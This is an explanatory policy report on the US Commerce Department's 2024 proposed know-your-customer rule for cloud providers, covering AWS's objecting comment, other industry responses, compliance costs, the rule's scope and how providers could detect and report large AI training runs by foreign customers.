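# Amazon Web Services' 2024 comment on the US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

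## What the proposed rule required and what AWS filed

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, proposed a rule for American cloud companies. The rule would require them to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreign person trains certain large AI models on their machines. It was modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) duty in banking, which requires banks to verify who their clients are. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, filed a comment objecting that the rule would work against its own national security aims, partly because it might push customers toward foreign providers.

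### Rented servers and the difficulty of tracing their users

The rule concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. A company that needs a hundred servers for a week can rent them, install its own operating system and programs, and then give them up without owning or maintaining a machine. Someone who wants to break into an American company's network can rent servers in the same way.

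The government's complaint dates from January 2021, when Trump (2021) wrote in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* that foreign attackers use rented American servers and then move to replacement infrastructure, destroying the evidence before officials can obtain information through legal process. An investigator who traces an attack to a rented server can compel the provider to hand over its customer records, but those records may contain little information. Companies told Commerce in 2021 that providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

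Foreign resellers make attackers harder to trace. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with a US provider to resell its service. The provider's records then show the reseller's name, and only the reseller might have the attacker's. In its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that such resellers might not track identity at all.

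The way this abuse works is well described, but how often it happens is much less clear. On the day Trump signed the order, his National Security Advisor, O'Brien (2021), claimed that abuse of American cloud infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the intrusions at the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. He offered no data. Three years later, when Commerce asked the industry to pay for a remedy, its Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that it could not calculate with certainty the number of attacks on the industry, and that it lacked the data to put a precise monetary value on the rule's benefits.

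### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Section 1 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The order set out the records that providers would have to keep, required the Secretary to avoid burdening them unduly, and allowed exemptions for companies that follow good security practice. Section 2 called for a power to restrict accounts linked to particular foreign countries or persons.

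The 180 days ended in July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September the Department of Commerce published an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. The notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), set a deadline of 25 October and opened docket DOC-2021-0007, the public file that later also held the 2024 comments. Commerce asked what providers already collected, how European and Californian privacy law would affect new record-keeping, whether the government should audit compliance, and whether checks on foreigners would in practice force providers to run the same checks on everyone.

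Commerce received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, many commenters supported record-keeping duties, and most expected substantial compliance costs. Some thought any such rule would fail because malicious actors are savvy enough to get around identity checks. Others warned that American companies would lose business because of the power to restrict accounts, since foreign customers could move to providers headquartered elsewhere. AWS later gave a similar warning about the rule as a whole.

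The Biden administration kept pursuing the plan in the meantime. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* described how officials fought industry pressure to keep the KYC policy in the March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, and how the backlash from executives at Amazon and other large technology companies then intensified. Amazon's opposition was therefore no surprise when AWS filed its comment.

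Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added artificial intelligence to the rulemaking. Section 4.2(c) of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to propose that US providers report foreign persons who use their services to train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. It also called for a ban on foreign resellers who fail to pass on the same information. Section 4.2(d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose that US providers make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, included in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden presented both sets of requirements as additions, under the same emergency powers, to the record-keeping program that Trump had begun.

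The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined both presidents' instructions in one proposed rule, published 91 days after Biden signed his order. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), noted that other industries already have similar know-your-customer (KYC) requirements. Fortune (2024) compared the proposal to rules in finance that day and added that American providers feared a disadvantage if allied countries did not adopt comparable measures. Amazon did not immediately comment.

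### The identification duty, step by step

The proposal centered on the Customer Identification Program (CIP), the written procedures a provider would use to collect, verify and keep customers' identifying information. BIS let each company adapt much of the program to its size, products and risks, but made some steps compulsory for all providers.

A provider would begin by deciding whether the prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. A US person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The rule would cover the account unless the customer and every beneficial owner were US persons. For example, a software company incorporated in Delaware might have a co-founder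 who is a French citizen, lives in Lyon and holds 30 percent of the shares. The company is a US person but the co-founder is not, so the provider would have to identify and verify the co-founder before opening the account.

This sorting affects American customers too, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in the preamble, writing that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The draft regulation is narrower and requires the minimum data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For anyone who claims to be a US person, it requires "reasonable due diligence" but does not specify how much paperwork that involves. Commerce had raised this problem in its 2021 questions, and the 2024 text did not fully resolve it.

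From each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have to obtain at least:

- a full legal name or, for a business, every name under which it operates;
- an address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the jurisdiction under whose laws it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
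- an email address;
- a telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which anyone reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

Customers supply a name or card number once, when they sign up, but the log of IP addresses grows with every access for as long as the account is in use. Trump's order had also listed a national identification number. BIS left it out because it considered checking such numbers unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

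The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. The program would also have to set out when to refuse an account, when to close one, and what redress to offer a legitimate customer who could not be verified. BIS also wanted each program to set the terms on which a customer could use an account during verification, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify first. The agency invited comments on whether to allow this early access.

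The provider would then keep a record of the identifying information, any documents it relied on, its methods and their results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used the account, and protect them from employees and outsiders with no need to see them. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically recheck the information it held.

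Finally, each provider would certify its program to Commerce at the start and once a year afterward. The certification would describe the provider's verification tools, state its number of customers, list all its foreign resellers, and account for every foreign customer whose identity remained unverified, including the date the provider would cut that customer off. BIS estimated that identifying, verifying and recording would take an employee twenty minutes on average, and that the annual review and certification would take eight to twenty-four hours. BIS expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. A provider could avoid most of these duties by obtaining an exemption for an abuse deterrence program (ADP), a program to detect and stop misuse of its services.

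### Foreign resellers

US companies that resell cloud services would themselves count as providers, but they could adopt the program of the company whose services they resell. BIS could not regulate foreign resellers as directly, so it proposed to place requirements on their US suppliers. Each US provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers maintained a CIP to the same standard, and to file annual certifications for them. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have ten calendar days to produce it.

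A provider that received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, would also have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of malicious use. This part of the plan addresses the government's complaint about tracing most directly, because the reseller knows the end customer. It also makes an American company answerable for paperwork done abroad by businesses it does not control. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not know how many such businesses there are, because providers treat the number as proprietary, so it assumed that about half of US providers had at least one.

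### Special measures and penalties

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose two "special measures". One would prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by foreign persons in a country where significant numbers of people offer or obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and the other would do the same for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider whether it would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Trump had ruled out imposing any until 180 days after the final identification rules.

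The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind both executive orders. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Violations would include failing to maintain a CIP and continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that lacked one.

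### The comment from AWS

The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment in docket DOC-2021-0007. *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership* (Friedman, 2024) put the number of comments at nearly 500, while *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, counted 522 submissions. On either count, the response was more than twenty times as large as in 2021. Microsoft also commented and wanted BIS to cut back the data that providers would have to collect, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). BSA, a software trade association, asked for a rule focused more tightly on foreign ownership.

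Sara Friedman reported on AWS's comment in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity on 29 May 2024. The freely readable opening of *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) says the company urged Commerce to clarify the proposal, and quotes part of one sentence from the letter, stopping before the sentence ends. AWS wrote that the rule "actually would detract from these objectives", meaning the government's national security objectives, by potentially sending customers elsewhere and diverting resources from more effective work. The article also describes the rule as "ineffective", but that word is outside the quotation marks and so is Friedman's paraphrase.

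This account of AWS's position is based on that partial sentence, not the full letter. Microsoft, BSA and other commenters made related arguments at greater length, but AWS may not have agreed with them.

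## AWS's case against mandatory customer identification

In the sentence Friedman reported from its letter, AWS argued that the rule would be ineffective, that it could drive customers to foreign cloud companies and to "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (servers that a business runs itself), and that it would divert resources from "effective efforts" against malicious activity. If only the first claim is true, the rule is a waste of money. AWS needed at least one of the other two to conclude that the rule would do harm. Other commenters offered their own evidence for all three.

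### Evading the identity check

The Department of Commerce (2024) wrote in its draft regulation that identifying customers would help prevent foreign attackers from using American cloud services and help law enforcement obtain records about those who do. The rule would fail at both only if attackers could easily get past the check and the information they left with the provider was useless to investigators.

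Commenters wrote most about how attackers could evade the identity check. In its 2021 *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a policy think tank, expected attackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) repeated the list.

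The proposal also left attackers an easier way around it, because providers would verify only foreign customers. Steve Kelly, an executive at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers could recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or invent an American persona and sign up from a US internet address. He thought the requirement would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers.

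Commerce could stop foreign customers from posing as Americans by having providers verify Americans as well. ITIF argued in 2021 that there was no other way. But verifying everyone would cost far more. A lighter check on Americans would make the rule cheaper but easier to evade, so a critic who calls the rule both ineffective and too expensive is describing a trade-off.

The Department of Commerce knew about the evasion argument from the 2021 comments but did not estimate how many attackers would evade identification. Its case rests more on helping investigations than on preventing attacks. Investigators could obtain useful identification records through legal process, and the department justified the two-year retention period as giving them time to do so. An attacker who gives a false name might still leave a real cryptocurrency wallet in the file, though a careful one would not.

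The evasion argument holds up well for state hackers but is weaker for criminals with less money and patience. Bryson Bort, the founder of a security startup, told The Record that KYC "adds a step, but doesn't unilaterally solve it". Kelly said customer identification might prove "of limited value", which is easier to defend than "ineffective".

### The 2023 advisory report and Amazon's part in it

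Several commenters relied on the same document, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). It came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), through which industry executives advise the White House. In December 2022 the White House asked NSTAC to study companies' voluntary efforts against abuse of American infrastructure, and to recommend improvements that kept those efforts voluntary and led by the private sector.

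The committee found that companies cannot quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones, and that rules aimed at foreigners would give attackers more reason to look American. It concluded that the identification requirement in Trump's 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign actors and could cause friction with allies.

According to The Record, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, co-authored the report with Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom. They had significant support from Jordana Siegel, who led AWS's public policy on cybersecurity and data protection. Schmidt presented the recommendations at the committee's September 2023 meeting, whose agenda included a vote on the draft (NSTAC, 2023). An Amazon spokesperson said that Schmidt had acted as a member of the committee and that the members had approved the recommendations unanimously.

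The White House was displeased, and a senior official told The Record that in most industries "responsible companies understand who their customers are". Mark Montgomery, who had run the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, called the report disappointing and wondered whether anyone in the industry believed cloud computing needed higher standards.

An Amazon executive co-wrote a report against customer identification, and trade groups then cited it to Commerce as expert opinion. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* repeats one of the committee's findings almost word for word, without credit. The commenters largely agreed with one another, partly because they were drawing on the same text. Amazon's involvement does not make the findings wrong, but it affects how much weight the later comments add.

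In its draft report, NSTAC attributed the view that identification rules can do "more harm than good" to "multiple briefers", the outside experts and officials who had spoken to it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies and other internet businesses, cited NSTAC itself for that view, and The Record attributed the phrase to the report. The draft also said that briefers' views on KYC were mixed. Some government officials thought KYC would improve threat monitoring by standardizing the data that providers collect, while at least one official said they had no data on whether it would be useful.

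NSTAC also admitted that nobody had shown it any rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, and that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. Its prediction that KYC would not work therefore has about as little data behind it as Commerce's prediction that it would.

The rule also changed after NSTAC voted on its assessment of Trump's order. Commerce dropped the national identification numbers and added duties covering foreign resellers. The reseller duties answer one of the briefers' better objections, that the abuser is often a reseller's customer whom a US regulation might never reach.

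### Losing customers to foreign clouds and private servers

AWS's second premise holds only if legitimate customers dislike the check more than they dislike switching providers, and a foreign rival offers a comparable service without a similar check. For the loss of these customers to damage national security, and not just American sales, they would also have to move to a provider that is less secure or less helpful to American investigators.

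The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought business customers were the most likely to leave, since they would have to disclose sensitive ownership information and keep it up to date. Foreign rivals would not have to rebuild their sign-up systems and could charge less. The coalition added that customers might move to companies more exposed to cyberattack or to pressure from foreign governments. The US-China Business Council said Huawei and Alibaba would likely benefit, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about foreign data collection.

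In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), and ten other associations warned that European customers might suspect American providers of gathering personal data for the police. They feared for the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which lets European companies send personal data to the United States. ITIF had argued in 2021 that checking identity documents from around the world, in many languages, would delay sign-ups, and that law-abiding customers might not want to send scans of their papers.

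These mechanisms are reasonable, but none of these groups estimated how many customers would leave. That number depends heavily on what other countries do, because a customer who leaves AWS to avoid an identity check gains nothing if the next provider also runs one. ITIF noted in 2021 that the European Union was considering its own requirement to identify business customers, and urged the US government to coordinate.

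Attackers might also leave, though it is debatable whether that counts as a failure. Some briefers told NSTAC that attackers would move to uncooperative foreign providers, where American companies could no longer spot them. The committee noted that this would bring both opportunities and problems, depending on the agency. An investigator who relies on American courts would lose access, while an intelligence agency that collects information overseas might not.

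Other commenters paid less attention to the other half of AWS's premise, the move to on-premises servers. A company that already rents its computing seems unlikely to buy and maintain its own machines to avoid an identity check. A foreign company that still runs old servers might more plausibly put off moving to the cloud because of the extra paperwork. AWS would be right only if enough companies did that and their own servers were less secure than rented ones.

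The Department of Commerce replied that providers would have leeway in designing their programs, which it expected to be "flexible and minimally burdensome". That leeway might reduce the number of customers who leave, but Commerce did not estimate the lost business. All seven categories in its cost analysis are administrative.

### The cost of compliance

AWS's third premise, about diverted resources, depends first on how much the rule would cost. The Department of Commerce estimated that it would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on a core group of 25 providers. The high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although Commerce thought most of them did not sell cloud infrastructure.

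| Commerce's assumptions and results | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| Companies that would run an identification program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff cost per account, at about 20 minutes | $39 | $39 |
| Yearly cost of running the programs | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Yearly cost of updating the programs | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
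| Total per year, all seven categories | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The high total is about $93,000 per company, less than half the cost of one full-time manager at the rate Commerce used. A cost that small would divert very little from other work. But Commerce reached that figure by assuming that no company would have to check more than 1,000 new accounts a year. It gave no source for that number and applied it to both small resellers and the four large providers that, in its own assessment, dominate the market.

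Suppose, purely for illustration, that one large provider opens one million new foreign accounts a year, and that each takes the 20 minutes Commerce allowed for identification, verification and records. Without automation, that is about 333,000 hours of work a year, or 160 full-time staff. At Commerce's rate of $118 an hour, the work would cost that one company about $39 million a year, compared with the $38,940 Commerce assumed at the high end. AWS might open more or fewer foreign accounts than this. Automation could remove much of the staff time, but the provider would then have to pay for the software or an outside verification service.

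Commerce left out other costs by counting only new accounts, even though providers would also have to tell it how and when they planned to verify existing foreign customers. It estimated that setting up a program would take 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million, because sign-up systems built to take payments cannot check identity documents.

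The coalition's comparison with banks overstates the work involved. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people doing these reviews, and most completed only 2,000 to 4,000 a month. Even combining the most reviews with the fewest staff gives only eight reviews per employee per month. Work that slow looks more like an investigation of a complex client than a check on someone renting a server. The proposed rule doesn't clearly require such work, though the coalition had a point that a nervous provider couldn't clearly tell from it where to stop.

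Another reason Commerce expected modest costs was that it believed many providers already collect the required information. The coalition disagreed, and The Record reported that cloud companies mostly do not gather customers' information at sign-up because of the expense. The dispute is partly about what counts as collecting. A provider that bills by card will usually hold an email address and payment details, as companies had told Commerce in 2021, but holding these details does not verify that the customer's name is real. The coalition also said that providers "rarely, if ever" ask who owns a customer.

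The rule would probably cost a large provider far more than Commerce estimated. Whether it would also weaken security depends on who does the work. A provider could hire clerks to check documents, but it would need engineers to rebuild its sign-up process. The coalition argued that this would leave even the largest companies with fewer resources for detecting attacks. The argument is more convincing for small companies, some of which, according to NSTAC, already lack basic protections against abuse because of the cost.

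### The exemption for abuse deterrence programs

Opponents of the rule mostly wanted the government to build on what providers already do to catch abuse. CCIA and its co-signatories listed account-opening requirements, risk analysis based on customer behavior, automatic detection of suspicious activity, and fast incident response. NSTAC had also recommended that such practices shape any action Commerce took. Whether AWS asked for the same thing is unconfirmed, because its quoted sentence includes the phrase "effective efforts" but breaks off before any description of them.

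Section 7.306 of the proposed rule already partly did this by offering an exemption to providers with an abuse deterrence program (ADP). An exempt provider would still have to report AI training by foreign customers. The program would center on "red flags", which the Department of Commerce defined as patterns or activities that indicate possible malicious use. A provider would identify the red flags relevant to its services from past incidents, known vulnerabilities and outside warnings. It would then watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to keep it current and oversee its resellers.

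This approach avoids the main weakness of identity checks, because an account that starts scanning for vulnerable computers looks suspicious whatever name is on it. It also funds the work that AWS feared the rule would displace. However, it does not guarantee investigators a verified name. Commerce partly made up for this by counting voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in a provider's favor.

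To get the exemption, a provider would describe its program in a written submission. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. The Secretary would consider whether the program suited the provider's size and services, how well it dealt with red flags, and whether the provider supervised its resellers. Joining an industry consortium to share threat data would also help. The draft set no deadline for a decision. An exempt provider would report changes to its program every year, and Commerce could revoke the exemption "at any time".

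That last provision drew the most consistent criticism. A company could spend heavily on an ADP, lose its exemption, and then be breaking the law because it had no identification program. The US-China Business Council thought this left companies little incentive to apply, and was unsure whether they could start with an ADP or had to build an identification program first. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that an ADP could be more work than the duty it replaced. It also pointed out that a provider could notice one of the listed red flags, suspicious identity evidence, only if it collected such evidence. This objection is weaker, since Commerce offered the red flags as examples.

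The Institute for Security and Technology proposed the most specific changes. It wanted Commerce to make the ADP the default and customer identification the fallback. Commerce would publish the minimum elements of an acceptable program and pause the one-year compliance deadline while a company made a good-faith effort to build one. Before revoking an exemption, Commerce would give the provider a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The institute also hoped that cloud companies in allied countries might join the consortium voluntarily, which would reduce the advantage of moving abroad. Its paper *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* develops the idea further and recommends a consortium approach.

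## Which services and AI training runs the rule would cover

The draft's definition of infrastructure as a service determines which companies would have to identify their customers and which would have to report AI training. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the definition "intentionally expansive" in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### The definition and its edge cases

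Section 7.301 of the draft would cover any service that provides processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources and lets the customer run "software that is not predefined", such as an operating system or an application. This clearly includes virtual servers, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine, and whole physical machines rented to one customer. The rule would apply whether or not the provider helps to run the system and whether or not the customer pays, so a free trial of a virtual server would bring the same duties as a paid subscription.

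The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) read its own definition more broadly in the preamble, the explanatory text published with the draft. It said the definition includes all services whose customers contract with someone else for access to hardware they do not manage. This reading drops the condition about software. BIS gave three examples: content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors so that pages load faster; proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic and can hide where it came from; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer.

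| Service | Definition's wording | BIS's preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual server | Covered | Covered |
| Free trial of a virtual server | Covered | Covered |
| Content delivery network | Doubtful, unless customers can run their own programs on it | Covered |
| Domain name resolution | Doubtful | Covered |
| Domain name registration | Not covered | Not covered |
| Finished software sold online | Not covered if customers only use the seller's program | Unclear |
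| Virtual server sold by a US provider's foreign subsidiary | Not covered | Not covered |

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the preamble contradicts the definition. A content delivery network's customers choose which files it copies, but they cannot run programs on its servers. A virtual private network, which encrypts traffic, might count as a proxy service, but its customers choose little more than a server's location. The coalition wrote that if storing and passing on customers' data were enough, the rule would also cover email, messaging and cloud storage.

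The coalition is right about the wording. BIS had an understandable reason to go further, since a proxy can help an attacker hide. But to cover proxies, it would need to name them in the regulation or remove the condition about software.

BIS excluded domain registration because a company that registers a web address for a customer provides no computing resource. The coalition replied that registration and resolution are closely connected, and asked BIS to confirm that the rule would not cover a registrar just because it also resolves the names it sells. The coalition had reason to worry about broad readings, because the Motion Picture Association had already told Commerce that web hosting and domain registration were both covered.

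Under the proposed rule, only a US person can be a US provider, whatever service it sells. The term "US person" includes an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. An American provider's Dublin office would have to comply if it were a branch, but not if it were a separate Irish company. The Irish company might still count as a foreign reseller if it sold capacity from its parent's account.

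These uncertainties affect how many companies the rule would reach. The coalition thought the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting best matched the definition. That category contains more than 17,000 companies, far above Commerce's high estimate.

### Narrower definitions

The coalition proposed new definitions of "software" and "predefined". "Software" would cover only applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems. Software would count as "predefined" unless the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities, so templates or scripts chosen from a menu would still be predefined. These definitions would put blog-hosting platforms and proxies outside the rule.

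The first change would narrow the rule very little, because someone who can run any program on a rented server can run a harmful one. The second would account for most of the narrowing, but it might exclude too much, because a provider could argue that its whole service falls outside the rule if customers cannot alter one component.

The coalition also wanted to exempt mass-market services from customer identification, as long as the provider could suspend customers for illegal use. It used "mass-market" to mean services designed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. The exemption would leave a serious gap, since an attacker who needs a few servers for a week could rent them from such a service.

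BSA (2024) asked Commerce to exclude software as a service and platform as a service by name. Software as a service means finished programs that customers use over the internet. With platform as a service, customers build applications with the provider's tools on machines the provider manages. BSA thought the draft already excluded both because the provider predefines what customers use. The US-China Business Council described these services in nearly the same words but concluded that the definition arguably covered them.

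BSA's reading works for finished software but is weaker for platforms, whose customers often run code they wrote. Morrison Foerster also thought platform services could be covered.

AWS's positions on narrowing the definition and on AI reporting are unconfirmed. AWS did not sign the associations' joint letter, and BSA does not list Amazon as a member.

### When a provider would have to report AI training

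Section 7.308 would require a US provider to report any "covered transaction" it has "knowledge" of. A covered transaction is one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in training a large AI model with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. Providers with an ADP exemption would still have to report these transactions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the key terms broadly. "Training" is any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it could include adjusting an existing model as well as building a new one. A "transaction" includes one that has only been proposed. "Knowledge", a term BIS took from its export controls, includes awareness that something is highly likely. The government can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning more.

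This standard does not require a provider to inspect every customer's programs. A provider that saw no sign of a large training run would have nothing to report, but one that saw strong signs could not protect itself by not asking. The proposal is worded less carefully elsewhere. Its preamble describes a violation as failing to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" about, which might punish providers that honestly did not know.

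The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. The draft does not specify which date applies when the two differ. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its US supplier, which would have to file that report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Providers would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions or correct an error. If a reseller failed to comply and did not fix the problem, the US provider would have to suspend service to the reseller.

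Each report would identify the foreign customer in much the same detail as the identification program, including its ultimate beneficial owner. It would then describe the training run:

- the estimated number of computing operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip;
- the policies protecting the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior;
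- security incidents in the previous four years that exposed model weights or source code, or caused other major damage.

BIS estimated that a report would take twenty minutes on average.

The draft illustrates the reporting duty with four examples. In the first, a foreign company signs an agreement with a US provider to train a model that meets the technical conditions. In the second, a US company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the recipient will use them to train such a model. In the third, a US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer, but after training starts, changes to the procedure or new findings give it reason to believe the model will meet the conditions. The company must then report the transaction. In the fourth, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in someone else's building.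 The company doing the training, not the building's owner, must report it.

All four examples are easy in that the company that reports has negotiated the training, invested in the customer or is training the model itself. Commenters were mostly worried about a foreign customer who rents thousands of chips through an ordinary account without explaining why, and none of the examples covers that case.

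### What cloud providers can observe

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers cannot monitor what customers run, and often lack the staff to judge an AI model even if they could see it. The US-China Business Council said customers store extremely sensitive data in the cloud because providers generally cannot look at it. BSA said contracts and some local laws also restrict providers' access.

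These statements are largely correct about code and data but much less convincing about the size of a training run, because providers have to measure usage to bill customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which drew partly on six interviews with commercial providers, found that providers already record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, and that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to falsify. Providers also commonly measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their data centers working.

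Heim and colleagues concluded that this information would probably let a provider recognize very large training runs and estimate how many operations they use. In 2024 such a run would typically use tens of thousands of AI chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside internet. A provider could notice all of this without reading the customer's code.

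However, recognition is not certain. Earlier researchers had sorted computing jobs with about 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves and on few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers might also disguise their work, though doing so would probably slow it down.

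Later experiments improved on those results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2% accuracy from routine chip readings such as power and temperature, without access to customers' data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used only the power draw of a single Nvidia chip and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. A provider could not use either method to learn what a model was for or whether it could help an attacker.

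The objection applies to only part of the report. A provider would know the chip type and could estimate the number of operations from its own records. It would usually have to ask the customer about the planned completion date, most training practices and the security of the model's weights. CCIA and its co-signatories were right in their joint letter that providers do not readily have information about training and cybersecurity practices.

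The coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's own certification of whether its model met the conditions. BSA preferred foreign customers to report directly to the government, with the provider checking only that they had done so. An honest AI company could answer the questions better than its cloud provider, but a dishonest one could lie. Heim and colleagues offered a better arrangement, in which customers declare what they are doing and providers compare the declaration with actual usage. Few customers rent enough chips to train the largest models, so a provider could investigate doubtful cases individually.

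### The size threshold

BIS left the technical conditions for coverage, including how large a model would have to be, to later interpretive rules, which Commerce would update as technology advanced. Companies therefore had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

The rest of the definition covered capabilities that could aid or automate parts of a cyberattack, along with social engineering and the spread of misinformation. The coalition objected that almost any model could qualify, since even generating phone numbers might help someone with bad intentions. It argued that without a numerical threshold, providers would have to report every foreign customer working on AI.

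BSA suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer had access to a large, defined amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations (single calculations, typically additions or multiplications). BSA admitted that this threshold could cover customers who were not training a large model, because providers could not always tell what the computing was for. The threshold could also miss powerful smaller models. But a provider can count operations much more easily than it can judge a model's capabilities.

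To see what the threshold would mean, suppose that a customer rents 10,000 chips, that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and that all of them work continuously on one model:

- 10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second;
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

If the customer reserved the chips for a year, the provider could tell at signing that the contract was large enough to reach the threshold. If the customer rented them month by month, each month would supply only about a tenth of the threshold, and the provider might not know whether the run would continue. The words "could result" matter most for monthly rentals, and the draft does not specify how likely the result must be.

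A provider can work out from a customer's bill the largest training run the customer could have done. But the customer might instead be training dozens of smaller models, or using the chips to answer questions from the public with a model it had already trained. To tell which, the provider would need usage patterns or an explanation from the customer.

A customer could also split the work between providers. If it trained a model for 145 days with one provider and then moved the unfinished model to another, each would count only about half of the 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended estimating how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total number of operations it has used. A high rate would show that the customer was capable of a very large run, even if its total was still below the threshold.

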